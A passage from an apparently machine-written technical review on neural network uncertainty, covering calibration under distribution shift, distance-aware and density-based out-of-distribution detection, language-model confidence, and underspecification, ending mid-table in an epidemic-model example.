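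The same thing happens wherever the training inputs satisfy a fixed linear relation. If two neighbouring pixels are always equal, the data determine only the sum of their weights, and the difference comes from the prior. When noise makes the pixels unequal, this random difference affects the prediction. Convolutional layers reuse the same weights at every position, so black edges alone affect them less, but they are vulnerable if all the small patches in the training images satisfy the same linear relation.

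If this explanation is right, noise should hurt Bayesian networks more than rotating or moving an image, which mostly preserves relations between neighbouring pixels. The experiments support this prediction. On MNIST, the Bayesian networks were most competitive under shearing, scaling, rotation and shifting, while on CIFAR-10 noise hurt them most. Izmailov and colleagues also added noise only along directions in which the MNIST training images hardly vary. This lowered the Bayesian network's accuracy but barely affected the ordinary network. When the noise was along directions with a lot of natural variation, the two were similarly robust. In the earlier HMC experiments, the Bayesian network was 44% accurate on the most severely pixelated CIFAR-10 images, compared with 69% for the ordinary network.

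Variational inference fits the explanation less well. It reached 75.4% on corrupted images, even though its penalty pulls undetermined weights back to the prior, which would be expected to make it fail in the same way. In that comparison it started from the weights of an ordinarily trained network, and the distributions of the unused weights may never have widened fully.

As a remedy, Izmailov and colleagues proposed a first-layer prior whose variance in each direction grows with the variance of the training inputs in that direction. Weights that the data can't determine then stay close to zero. With this prior, Bayesian networks became competitive with deep ensembles in two of the three main settings, a simple network on MNIST and a convolutional one on CIFAR-10. In the third, a convolutional network on MNIST, the prior helped little without a further change. The CIFAR-10 network also still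 did worse than a single ordinary network when the researchers changed the contrast. Because HMC is so slow, all these tests used small networks and datasets.

### Distance from the training data

A standard classifier's confidence depends on how far an input is from the boundary between classes. An input unlike anything in the training data can be far from every boundary and so receive high confidence, and all members of an ensemble may make the same mistake. In *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2020) argued that confidence should depend on the input's distance from the training data.

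They derived this from a worst-case argument. Nothing in the training data restricts what the labels of unfamiliar inputs may be. If $q(x)$ is the probability that input $x$ comes from the familiar domain, the prediction with the best worst-case Brier score over $K$ classes is

$$p(y \mid x) = q(x)\,p_{\text{familiar}}(y \mid x) + \bigl(1 - q(x)\bigr)\frac{1}{K}$$

Suppose a ten-class model gives its top class a probability of 0.9, and the input has an even chance of being unfamiliar. The recommended confidence is $0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.5$. The rule is cautious because an unfamiliar input may still resemble a known class, as a pickup truck resembles a truck more than a frog.

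Their method, the spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process (SNGP), approximates this behaviour with two changes to an ordinary network. It replaces the last layer with a Gaussian process, which judges the similarity of two inputs by the distance between their hidden features $h$ and $h'$:

$$k(h, h') = \exp\bigl(-\|h - h'\|^2/2\bigr)$$

At a distance of 1 the similarity is 0.61, and at a distance of 3 it is 0.01. The variance of the raw scores is small near training examples and grows as the similarity to them falls. The program averages the softmax probabilities over this variance, which lowers confidence. An exact Gaussian process would be too slow for large datasets, so SNGP approximates it with a Bayesian linear model on 1,024 fixed random features. The rest of the network runs only once per input.

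Distance between features is useless if the earlier layers map different inputs to the same place, as in the example of the foggy wolf that looks like a dog to the last layer. Liu, Padhy and colleagues (2022), in *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness*, call this feature collapse. SNGP counters it with spectral normalisation. After each training step, the program estimates how much each hidden weight matrix can stretch a vector and shrinks the matrix if the factor exceeds a limit. In a residual network, each block adds a correction $g(x)$ to its input $x$. If $g$ can change distances by at most a factor $\alpha < 1$, then after $L - 1$ blocks

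$$(1-\alpha)^{L-1}\,\|x - x'\| \;\leq\; \|h(x) - h(x')\| \;\leq\; (1+\alpha)^{L-1}\,\|x - x'\|$$

so two different inputs can never get exactly the same features. The guarantee is weak for deep networks, though. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and ten blocks, the features could still shrink a distance to a thousandth of its original size. The case for the method therefore depends mostly on experiments.

The table shows results on CIFAR-10 with a large 28-layer network, averaged over ten seeds. The last two quality columns show how well each method detects images of unknown classes, measured by the area under the precision–recall curve, where 1 is perfect. CIFAR-100 is the harder case because its images look much like those in CIFAR-10.

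| | Accuracy, corrupted | ECE, corrupted | Detecting house numbers | Detecting CIFAR-100 | Time per image (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 72.9% | 0.153 | 0.781 | 0.835 | 3.9 |
| Monte Carlo dropout, ten passes | 70.0% | 0.116 | 0.971 | 0.832 | 27.1 |
| Deep ensemble of ten | 77.9% | 0.087 | 0.964 | 0.888 | 38.1 |
| Spectral normalisation only | 72.5% | 0.178 | 0.974 | 0.859 | 5.2 |
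| Gaussian process only | 71.7% | 0.175 | 0.976 | 0.887 | 5.6 |
| SNGP | 74.6% | 0.090 | 0.990 | 0.905 | 6.3 |

SNGP's calibration on corrupted images was almost as good as the ensemble's, and it took about a sixth of the time. Either change alone made calibration worse than in the plain network, which supports the argument that the output layer needs features with meaningful distances. This result also fits the 2019 benchmark, where a Gaussian process as the last layer helped little. On corrupted CIFAR-100 images, SNGP had an ECE of 0.117, compared with 0.138 for the ensemble and 0.239 for a single network.

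The ensemble was still more accurate on corrupted images and had a better NLL, 0.815 compared with 0.935. SNGP's lead in detecting unknown classes may also be slightly overstated, because Liu and colleagues scored every method with an uncertainty measure they had found to work better for distance-aware models.

They also tested the methods on a practical language task, in which a chatbot must recognise requests that none of its 150 services can handle. On the same detection measure, SNGP scored 0.880, the ensemble 0.862 and a single network 0.757. The later paper reports that combining SNGP with ensembles or dropout improves results further, so developers with enough computing power can use them together.

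### Density models and likelihood ratios

Another approach leaves the classifier unchanged and trains a second model to estimate the density of the inputs, $p(x)$. The system would refuse to classify low-density inputs. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) found that this can fail badly in the DeepMind study *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*

They mainly used a flow, a network $f$ that converts an image into a list of numbers $z$ of the same length and can reverse the conversion. Training makes $z$ resemble a sample from a simple distribution, usually a Gaussian, and the density of an image is then

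$$\log p(x) = \log p_z\bigl(f(x)\bigr) + \log\left|\det \frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right|$$

where the last term accounts for how much $f$ stretches or compresses the space around $x$. The researchers report densities in bits per dimension, and a lower value means a more likely image.

| Training data | Test images from the same source | Images from another source |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 3.46 | 2.39 (house numbers) |
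| FashionMNIST clothing | 2.96 | 1.83 (handwritten digits) |

A density model trained on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs of animals and vehicles, rated images of house numbers as far more likely than new CIFAR-10 images. The difference was 1.07 bits per dimension, or about 3,300 bits per image, since each image has 3,072 dimensions. Two other types of density model behaved the same way. A model trained on house numbers did not rate CIFAR-10 images as more likely than new images of house numbers.

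The stretching term seemed responsible at first because it was higher for house numbers. But when Nalisnick and colleagues trained a flow in which this term is the same for every image, house numbers still had the higher density. They attribute the difference partly to the variance of the data. For example, suppose a Gaussian model with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 in each dimension receives data with the same mean but a variance of only 0.25. These data lie closer to the peak, so their log density is on average 0.54 bits per dimension higher than that of the training data, although they look nothing like typical training data.

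Ren and colleagues, whose bacterial DNA data the 2019 benchmark used, observed that background statistics strongly affect the density. They trained a second density model on inputs with random noise added, which destroys the meaningful content but leaves general background patterns mostly intact. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) explains the method by splitting each input into a background $x_B$ and a foreground $x_F$:

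$$\log\frac{p(x)}{p_0(x)} = \log\frac{p(x_B)\,p(x_F)}{p_0(x_B)\,p_0(x_F)} \approx \log p(x_F) - \log p_0(x_F)$$

Here $p$ is the main model and $p_0$ the one trained on noisy inputs. If both assign the background about the same density, it cancels, and the ratio depends only on the foreground. An invented example shows how this can reverse a ranking:

| Log density | Photograph | House number |
|---|---|---|
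| Background, both models | −8,000 | −5,000 |
| Foreground, main model | −1,000 | −1,400 |
| Foreground, background model | −1,300 | −1,350 |
| Total, main model | −9,000 | −6,400 |
| Likelihood ratio | +300 | −50 |

The main model alone gives the house number a higher likelihood than the photograph because the house number's plain background is easy to predict, while the ratio is correctly higher for the photograph. Ren and colleagues' ratio detected unknown bacteria better than the other methods they compared, and it also greatly improved detection with image models. The method depends on the amount of noise. With too little, the two models are nearly identical and the ratio is close to zero for every input, and with too much, the second model no longer learns the background it is supposed to cancel.

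Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà (2020) ran a harder test, on hospital records, in *Trust Issues*. They trained networks to predict deaths in intensive care and checked whether the networks' uncertainty could identify unfamiliar patients. They compared ensembles, dropout, variational inference and temperature scaling with two simple density models of the inputs. When they multiplied one randomly chosen measurement by up to 10,000, most of the classifiers became more confident, so their uncertainty was worse than guessing at finding the corrupted records. The density models and variational inference avoided this problem, but variational inference was much worse at predicting deaths.

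Ulmer and colleagues then removed whole groups of patients, such as those with epilepsy or kidney failure, from the training data and tested whether the models recognised them as unfamiliar. All methods failed on every group except newborns, whose measurements differed most from the rest. The density models usually failed less badly than the classifiers. They were also the best at telling apart two large collections of records from different hospitals, which barely overlapped when plotted together.

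## Later benchmarks and large pretrained models

Many of the methods that followed the 2019 benchmark were introduced in papers where their inventors ran the comparisons. In *Baselines for Uncertainty and Robustness in Deep Learning*, Nado and Tran (2021) point out that researchers often had to rebuild rival methods from written descriptions, and that later re-examinations often found that a simple, well-tuned method outperformed more sophisticated ones. The 2019 benchmark had a similar problem, since Ovadia and colleagues did not search for good dropout settings on ImageNet.

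In *Uncertainty Baselines*, Nado, Band and colleagues (2021) published tuned code for 19 methods, including deep ensembles, BatchEnsemble, dropout and SNGP, as a common reference point. By October 2021 the collection held 83 baselines on nine datasets. Each baseline is one method tuned with one network on one dataset and evaluated on at least five measures. The collection succeeded the 2019 benchmark and merged it with two others. *Uncertainty Baselines* lists the computing power needed for tuning as one reason fair comparisons were rare, and the released settings were meant to spare others that work. At that point, however, the complete tuning results and trained networks were available only for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease.

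Most networks in the collection were of the same kind as in earlier studies, such as the 50-layer residual network. A separate question was whether the 2019 conclusions also hold for larger models with broader pretraining.

### Newer image networks

In 2017, Guo and colleagues found that a large, accurate network was more overconfident than a small, old one. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021), by Matthias Minderer and colleagues at Google, compared the calibration and accuracy of recent image classifiers and found that the most recent models were among the best calibrated, particularly those without convolutions. The Vision Transformer, one such network, cuts an image into patches and learns which patches to relate to each other.

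Under distribution shift, larger models were better calibrated, while the amount of pretraining had no consistent effect. This suggests that architecture causes the differences in calibration, but developers also train model families differently, and comparing finished models can't separate the effects of architecture and training.

### Plex and a broader definition of reliability

Tran, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Plex*, at Google and Oxford, argued that researchers had concentrated too much on accuracy and calibration on ImageNet and its corrupted copies. They call a model reliable if it does well in three areas without adjustments for each task:

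- Uncertainty: calibration, knowing when to pass a case to a person, recognising unknown classes, and matching the disagreement among human labellers.
- Robust generalisation: accuracy and proper scores on familiar data, on altered inputs, and on small subgroups.
- Adaptation: learning from few examples, choosing which examples to have labelled, and giving good uncertainty estimates after seeing only a few.

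The paper tests its models on ten types of task, using 40 datasets. The models add BatchEnsemble and a modified last layer to large pretrained networks, a Vision Transformer for images and T5 for text. In the text model, the last layer is the Gaussian process from SNGP. The largest image model had 325 million weights, and pretraining used up to four billion images.

On ordinary image test sets, Plex roughly halved the ECE of the same pretrained networks without these additions, which was already below 2.5%. On six shifted image datasets, Tran and colleagues report an improvement of roughly 3%, probably meaning percentage points. Larger models and more pretraining images also improved calibration, which differs from what Minderer and colleagues found.

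Plex also provides evidence on whether ensembles are worth their extra computation. Moving up one model size took about four times as much compute, the same as an ensemble of four, and the larger single model tended to do better. But the comparison used ImageNet accuracy and an average over 139 measures, many of which depend mainly on accuracy. Most of these measures improved in step with the loss on the pretraining data, but calibration error did not. On text, the choice of method affected uncertainty more than size did, and the medium-sized Plex was on average better calibrated than the plain large model. The earlier results on CIFAR and ImageNet were similar, in that a bigger network matched an ensemble's accuracy more easily than its calibration.

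Retina scans were another exception. On scans from the same source as the training data, the best ensemble of 50-layer networks without pretraining reached 91.6% accuracy and an NLL of 0.25, compared with 90.0% and 0.28 for the largest Plex model. Tran and colleagues suspect that retina scans look too different from the pretraining photographs. On scans from other equipment and a different patient population, accuracy on the remaining cases did not rise steadily as the system referred more of its least confident cases to a doctor. Past a certain point, the models were referring correct diagnoses and keeping wrong ones.

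### Realistic shifts

Roschewitz and colleagues trained 420 models on eight tasks, with shifts such as new hospitals, different tissue stains, wildlife cameras in new places, and drawings instead of photographs. They trained some networks from scratch and fine-tuned others from large pretrained models such as CLIP and DINOv2. The fine-tuned models were clearly better calibrated on both ordinary and shifted data. After a further test, they attributed this to the pretraining rather than the models' larger size.

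Ensembles of three models improved calibration in both groups, and ensembles of fine-tuned models gave the best results overall. Temperature scaling each member before averaging gave better calibration under shift, while scaling the average worked better on familiar data. This is likely because averaging lowers confidence. Scaling afterwards corrects any underconfidence on familiar data, but the lower confidence is useful when accuracy drops under shift.

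For single models, the most effective remedy was to add unrelated texture images to the held-out data used for temperature scaling, about one for every ten ordinary images. This improved calibration under shift on all eight tasks, including medical ones, but worsened calibration on familiar data for several of them. Because the texture images have no correct label, they presumably raise the fitted temperature, which makes the model less confident on all inputs. The same change often made results worse for ensembles, perhaps because averaging had already lowered their confidence enough.

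Training can also make a model less confident. Roschewitz and colleagues combined label smoothing with a penalty on low-entropy predictions. For networks trained from scratch, and without any correction after training, this combination gave the lowest ECE under shift on seven of the eight tasks. On two of those, its ECE was half that of ordinary training. Here too, better calibration under shift often came with worse calibration on unshifted data.

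### Underconfident models

*Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) found that some newer networks are underconfident on ordinary ImageNet images. ConvNeXt, a convolutional network with features borrowed from transformers, was 86.2% accurate and had an ECE of 0.094. An older Vision Transformer was 81.8% accurate and had an ECE of 0.038. The more accurate model was therefore worse calibrated, the opposite of the trend in the 2021 study.

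As the corruption increased, ECE rose for the older networks and fell for three recent ones, ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA. On ImageNet-V2, a newer set of photographs collected by the original procedure, the recent networks' ECE was 0.022 to 0.037 lower than on the original images, while the older networks' ECE was 0.016 to 0.051 higher.

This doesn't mean that the recent networks' confidence falls enough when they are more likely to be wrong. Suppose a network has an accuracy of 0.86 and an average confidence of 0.77 on clean images. Corruption lowers both to 0.70. Confidence fell by only 0.07 while accuracy fell by 0.16, and the two match only because the network was underconfident to begin with. If temperature scaling first raises its confidence on clean images to 0.86, the same corruption might leave it at 0.79, which is 0.09 too high. Hekler and colleagues saw this happen with EVA, whose ECE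 on heavily corrupted images was worse with temperature scaling than without it.

They found that shift raised confidence relative to accuracy in every network, though less in the recent ones. The 2019 finding therefore still holds for these models, even where the ECE improves. The comparison also can't show what made the recent networks more stable, because all three were pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet, while two of the three older ones were not.

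Results on medical images suggest that architecture alone does not explain the stable calibration on ImageNet. Hekler and colleagues fine-tuned four of the architectures on photographs of skin lesions and then corrupted the test images. ECE again rose with the error rate for all four, including ConvNeXt and BEiT. The researchers conclude that the stability comes from extensive pretraining on similar pictures.

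### Satellite images under cloud

The least encouraging recent results come from satellite images. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) tested 16 image encoders, networks that turn a picture into a list of features. Eight had been trained on satellite or aerial images, and most of the others on ordinary photographs. They left the encoders unchanged and trained only a linear classifier on the features, as many users of such models do. They then added artificial cloud, sensor noise or motion blur to the images at five levels.

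On clean images from four datasets, average accuracy was 0.84 and ECE was below 0.04 for both kinds of encoder. Accuracy fell to 0.34 at the third level of cloud and to 0.15 at the fifth. Almost every model became overconfident, and temperature scaling did nothing to prevent this. The table compares the effect of temperature scaling here and in Hekler and colleagues' experiments.

| ECE | Before scaling | After scaling | Change |
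|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt, clean ImageNet | 0.094 | 0.016 | −0.078 |
| Vision Transformer, clean ImageNet | 0.038 | 0.021 | −0.017 |
| EVA, ImageNet with corruption level 4 | – | – | +0.018 |
| EVA, ImageNet with corruption level 5 | – | – | +0.034 |
| Satellite encoders, cloud level 3 | 0.400 | 0.403 | +0.003 |
| General-purpose encoders, cloud level 3 | 0.241 | 0.251 | +0.010 |

The lack of improvement is unsurprising because the classifiers were almost calibrated on the 400 clean images used for fitting, so the fitted temperature must have been close to 1. In the 2019 benchmark, temperature scaling still helped on corrupted photographs because the networks were clearly overconfident on clean ones.

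Ensembles helped a little at the third level of cloud, but not reliably. For the Prithvi encoder, the ensemble lowered the ECE by 0.026 at that level and raised it by 0.027 at the fifth. Unlike the original deep ensembles, each ensemble consisted of five linear classifiers on the same frozen encoder, so all five received the same misleading features. A linear classifier's loss also has no separate low regions, so different random starts lead to similar classifiers. Fort and colleagues' account of why ensembles work implies that such ensembles would bring little benefit.

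Replacing the linear classifier with a Gaussian process roughly halved the ECE under heavy cloud but tripled it on clean images, from about 0.036 to 0.108. Roschewitz and colleagues found the same trade-off.

Scores on clean images were also a poor guide to which models would do best under corruption. Lehmann and colleagues ranked the encoders by ECE on clean images and again under the third level of cloud, and the rankings had a correlation of only 0.07, where 1 means identical order. For accuracy it was 0.39. The accuracy gained by discarding the least confident tenth of predictions shrank to nothing as the corruption grew. Few developers could have noticed such problems, because none of the 152 papers on satellite models that the researchers examined reported a calibration measure.

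### What could reconcile the image studies

The disagreement comes partly from how severe the shifts were. An accuracy of 0.34 is far below what most users would accept, and Hekler and colleagues also found that temperature scaling stops helping when corruption is heavy. But a model should still report low confidence when the ground isn't visible in its input, so overconfidence is a failure even under severe shifts.

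The match between pretraining and use probably matters too. Pretraining gave the most stability on ImageNet, whose images resemble the pretraining data, and less on skin lesions and retina scans. But similar subject matter is not enough, since the satellite encoders had a higher average ECE than the general-purpose ones for all 15 combinations of corruption and level. Lehmann and colleagues suggest that encoders for ordinary photographs often see blurred and recoloured pictures during pretraining, while satellite encoders mostly see crops and flips. They also found that satellite encoders' features moved less under corruption, which may have kept the classifier's confidence high. The two groups also differ in size and architecture, so this explanation remains a hypothesis.

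Finally, Roschewitz and colleagues studied fine-tuned networks, as did Hekler and colleagues, while the satellite study trained only the last layer. Nobody has yet tested whether fine-tuning the satellite encoders would improve their calibration under cloud. Until someone varies these factors one at a time, the safest conclusion is that broad pretraining usually helps but may not for a new kind of image.

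Calibration also depends on how long a model trains. Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, tracked calibration during training. For a 50-layer network on CIFAR-10, ECE was lowest after 60 of 200 passes through the data and then rose, while accuracy improved only slightly. They saw the same pattern when fine-tuning a Vision Transformer and the language model Llama3-8B. These measurements used data similar to the training data, but they show that a developer who tracks only accuracy can miss a loss of calibration during fine-tuning.

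### Getting a confidence from free text

A language model gives a probability to each token it could write next. If it answers a multiple-choice question with a single letter, the probability of that letter serves as its confidence, as the probability of a class does in an image classifier. Confidence is harder to measure in free text because the same answer can be worded in many ways. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.3 to each of three sentences that name Paris as the capital of France. Its confidence in that answer is 0.9, but its most likely sentence has a probability of only 0.3.

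One way to measure a language model's confidence is to ask for it. Each question in *ConfidenceBench* (2026) also asks for the model's confidence as a whole number from 0 to 100. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) shows the model its earlier answer and asks it to choose from ten phrases, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", that each stand for a range of probabilities. Another way is to ask the same question several times and measure how often the answers agree in meaning. A third is to use a probe, a small classifier that predicts from the model's internal activations whether an answer is right.

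When a language model states its confidence in an answer, the number may reflect only the probabilities of its words. A Google DeepMind study, *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026), investigated whether it reflects anything more and when the model computes it. According to the summary in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), the model forms the estimate automatically while it writes the answer, stores it at nearby positions in the text and retrieves it on request. The stored information also explained variation in stated confidence that token probabilities did not. These results suggest some self-assessment but don't show that it is accurate. In small models, stated confidence can be almost useless even when a probe on the same questions separates right from wrong answers moderately well.

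Stated confidence also depends on how the question is asked. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) tested Gemma 3, GPT-4o and o1-preview in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*. The models became more confident in an answer because they had chosen it, and then tended to keep it. But they gave too much weight to advice that contradicted their answer, compared with advice that supported it. A user who asks "are you sure?" may therefore change the model's confidence without adding any information.

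### Calibration after post-training

Developers first pretrain a language model to predict text and then post-train it on examples of good answers and on human ratings. Pretrained models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, but post-training makes calibration worse even where accuracy improves, according to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026). The pretraining loss, NLL, rewards accurate probabilities, but ratings and benchmark scores usually don't. Most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so guessing scores higher on average.

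*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) traces part of post-trained models' overconfidence to the conversational format. The models are more confident in an answer when it appears as their own than when the same answer comes from the user, which suggests a remedy that needs no retraining. *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) proposes another remedy, which uses the pretrained model as a reference to fit a temperature for the post-trained one. This method needs no labelled answers, but it can only help where the pretrained model's probabilities are good.

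Recent models differ widely in calibration. On four-option questions, *ConfidenceBench* measured a smoothed ECE of 0.059 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.115 for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. The Gemini model was the most accurate in the comparison, at 82.7%, but Claude had the best Brier score. For the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, stated confidence had little relation to accuracy.

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) tested 11 models on reasoning tasks and found them overconfident on average. They were most overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on the easiest. This resembles the pattern in corrupted photographs, where confidence also falls less than accuracy as the task gets harder.

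### Unfamiliar tasks

Several 2026 studies tested whether a method fitted on one kind of question works on another. *CALIBER* (2026) trained models with 7 and 30 billion parameters to state their confidence before and after reasoning. It trained them only on mathematics problems, then tested them on science and general-knowledge questions. Calibration was better than with most competing methods, but clear errors remained.

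*Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) fitted confidence on some languages and tested it on others. Agreement between sampled answers gave an ECE of 0.08, compared with 0.14 for token probabilities. Probes are less dependable, and in *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) probes transferred reasonably well to new datasets in the same field, but not consistently from factual questions to mathematics.

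These results are consistent with the 2019 benchmark's finding that good calibration on familiar data is weak evidence of good calibration on unfamiliar data. They can't confirm its ranking of methods, because they mostly compare ways of estimating a single model's confidence rather than ensembles of separately trained models. Disagreement among one model's answers can also indicate uncertainty, but those answers may share an error that a separately trained model would not make.

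Even a well-calibrated model may be unable to filter out its errors without also withholding many correct answers. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, simulated a well-calibrated model that answers 25% of factual questions wrongly. Its confidence separated right from wrong answers with an AUC of 0.71, at the low end of the 0.70 to 0.85 range they found in published studies. To reduce its error rate to 5% by withholding uncertain answers, the model would have to withhold 52% of its correct ones. At an AUC of 0.85 it would still withhold about 28% of them, and it would need an AUC of at least 0.95 to withhold less than 5%.

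Yona and colleagues therefore recommend that models give uncertain answers but word them to show the doubt, so that a firm statement means the model would probably say the same if asked again. This would keep the correct answers that a strict threshold discards, but it can't warn the user when a model gives the same wrong answer every time.

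## Underspecification in three simple models

A confidence score comes from one trained model, but the same training procedure could usually have produced many others. Separately trained networks with the same accuracy make different predictions on individual images, which is why averaging their predictions helps. D'Amour and colleagues asked what this means for a developer who keeps only one network. If the candidates score equally well on the in-distribution test, the chosen model's behavior on other data may depend on chance.

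### The near-optimal set

Their definition starts from a model's predictive risk, which is its expected loss on new data from the training distribution $P$:

$$R_P(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\bigl[\ell(f(x), y)\bigr]$$

Here $\ell$ is the loss on a single prediction. If it is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the risk is the error rate. A pipeline searches a class $\mathcal{F}$ of models for one with low risk and then estimates that risk on held-out data. The near-optimal set $\mathcal{F}^* \subset \mathcal{F}$ contains all the models the pipeline could return with about the same low risk. In the version of the paper published in 2022, D'Amour and colleagues call a pipeline underspecified when it can return many distinct models with equally strong test performance.

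The definition leaves open how close "about the same" has to be, but the size of the test set gives a rough guide. An accuracy of 90% measured on 10,000 test images has a standard error of 0.3 percentage points, so a developer can't reliably rank two models whose accuracies differ by that much.

By this definition, nearly every neural network pipeline is underspecified, since changing the random seed is enough to produce different weights. This is harmless if the models behave alike wherever people use them, but it becomes a problem when users need something the test doesn't check. D'Amour and Heller describe underspecification as the gap between the requirements developers have in mind and those the pipeline enforces. *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (2025) studies such a requirement in a risk model for prostate cancer. Clinicians expect the predicted risk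 to move in one direction as certain measurements rise, and a model can violate this expectation while predicting well on average.

### Failures that all models share and failures that depend on the run

Besides underspecification, a model with a good test score can fail in use because of what D'Amour and colleagues call structural failure, where the best test score requires a spurious correlation. Their example is a network that diagnosed skin cancer from photographs and relied on surgical ink. Doctors had marked suspicious lesions before the photographs were taken, and their judgement may have drawn on information not visible in the picture. The ink therefore helps to predict the label in the training data, but a diagnostic tool should work before a doctor has decided which lesions to mark.

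Suppose a network that uses only the lesion reaches 85% accuracy on held-out photographs, and one that also uses the ink reaches 92%. Any pipeline that maximises accuracy will produce networks that use the ink, whatever the random seed, and they should all fail in a similar way on unmarked lesions. To get a network that works better on those lesions, the developer must accept a lower test score or change the data.

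Suppose instead that the shape of the lesion and the ink each allow 92% accuracy, and that using both adds nothing. Some training runs may then produce networks that rely on shape, while others produce networks that rely on ink. They have the same test score, but only those that rely on shape work on unmarked lesions. The developer could get a good network without losing any test accuracy, but nothing in the pipeline favours the good networks over the bad ones.

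A simple test for underspecification is to train the same network several times, changing only the seed, and compare the results on shifted data. Widely different results are evidence of underspecification. Similar results are harder to interpret. Every run might produce a network that relies on ink because ink is easier to learn, even though a network that relied on shape would score just as well. All the networks would then fail in the same way, even though the task did not force them to. Changing the seed also produces only some of the networks that a pipeline could return after small, seemingly harmless changes, so the spread between seeds probably understates the problem.

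### Rashomon sets and predictive multiplicity

Statisticians knew long before this that many models can fit the same data. Leo Breiman (2001) named this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which four witnesses give different accounts of the same event. In his simplest example, a linear regression uses five of 30 variables. There are about 140,000 ways to choose the five, and usually many of the resulting equations have an error within 1% of the lowest but lead to different conclusions about which variables matter.

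Breiman also trained a small neural network 100 times on simple data with three input variables, starting from new random weights each time. He found 32 distinct solutions with about the same test error. D'Amour (2021) writes in *Revisiting Rashomon* that he noticed this small version of his own experiment only after the Google study was complete. Breiman credited a 1989 textbook in which McCullagh and Nelder warned statisticians that data often support several models almost equally.

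Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, gave the idea a formal definition. Their Rashomon set contains every model in a class whose expected loss is at most $\epsilon$ above that of a reference model:

$$\mathcal{R}(\epsilon) = \bigl\{f \in \mathcal{F} : \mathbb{E}\,L(f) \leq \mathbb{E}\,L(f_{\text{ref}}) + \epsilon \bigr\}$$

This is close to the near-optimal set, but it also includes good models that no training run would find. Fisher and colleagues used it to calculate the most and the least that a well-performing model can rely on a given variable, such as a defendant's race.

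*Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, Calmon and Ustun, 2019) defines predictive multiplicity as models that perform almost equally well giving some people different predictions. In its example, 100 data points lie at the four corners of a square, 25 at each, and opposite corners have the same label, so no straight line can separate the two classes. The four best linear classifiers are each 75% accurate, but each gets a different corner wrong, so any two of them disagree on half the points. The prediction for every point depends on which of the four the developer picks.

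They found the same problem in a dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend. A model only 1% less accurate than the best one gave a different prediction for over 17% of people. For 44% of people, the prediction depended on which model within 1% of the best was used.

Marx and colleagues also prove a limit on this disagreement. If two classifiers disagree about a two-class example, one of them must be wrong. A model with an error rate of $\hat{R}$ and a competitor whose error rate is at most $\epsilon$ higher can therefore disagree on at most a fraction $2\hat{R} + \epsilon$ of the examples. For an error rate of 5% and $\epsilon = 1\%$, this is 11%. But the limit applies only to data on which both models have these low error rates. On shifted data their errors may be much higher, and the original test result places no limit on how often they disagree. Underspecification mainly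 concerns this case. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) bases its definition of underspecification on the number of ways to fit the training data that produce different predictions on out-of-distribution data.

Researchers disagree about where these effects are strongest. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, argues that many equally good models exist because outcomes are noisy. She expects fewer such models in tasks with little noise, such as image recognition, where a photograph of a chair always shows a chair. D'Amour thinks the effects are stronger in large neural networks, which have many more ways to predict well, including shortcuts that people wouldn't use.

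Both could be right, because noise is only one reason that data can fail to determine a model. For example, the edge pixels of the MNIST digits are always black, which leaves some weights undetermined however accurate the labels are.

### An epidemic with two possible futures

The first of the three examples in D'Amour and colleagues' paper needs only two parameters. A standard model of an epidemic, called SIR, divides a population into people who are susceptible, infected or recovered. If $s$, $i$ and $r$ are their shares, then

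$$\frac{ds}{dt} = -\beta s i, \qquad \frac{di}{dt} = \beta s i - \frac{i}{D}, \qquad \frac{dr}{dt} = \frac{i}{D}$$

Here $D$ is the average number of days a person stays infectious, and $\beta$ is the number of people an infected person would infect per day if everyone else were susceptible. The pipeline fits $\beta$ and $D$ to the number of infected people early in the epidemic and then forecasts the rest.

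Early on, almost everyone is susceptible, so $s$ is close to 1 and the equation for the infected becomes

$$\frac{di}{dt} \approx \Bigl(\beta - \frac{1}{D}\Bigr)\, i$$

The number of infected people grows exponentially at a rate of $\beta - 1/D$, and we can estimate only this difference from the early data. If the rate is 0.1 a day, cases double about every seven days. A disease that spreads quickly but lasts two days can produce the same growth as one that spreads slowly and lasts twenty.

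The two explanations lead to very different forecasts. Dividing the equation for $i$ by the equation for $s$ removes time:

$$\frac{di}{ds} = -1 + \frac{1}{Rs}, \qquad R = \beta D$$

$R$ is the number of people whom one infected person infects in total when everyone else is susceptible. Integrating from the start of the epidemic, where $s \approx 1$ and $i \approx 0$, gives $i = 1 - s + (\ln s)/R$. Infections peak when each infected person infects exactly one other, which happens at $s = 1/R$. The share of people infected at the peak is therefore

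$$i_{\max} = 1 - \frac{1 + \ln R}{R}$$

| | Short illness | Long illness |
|---|---|---|
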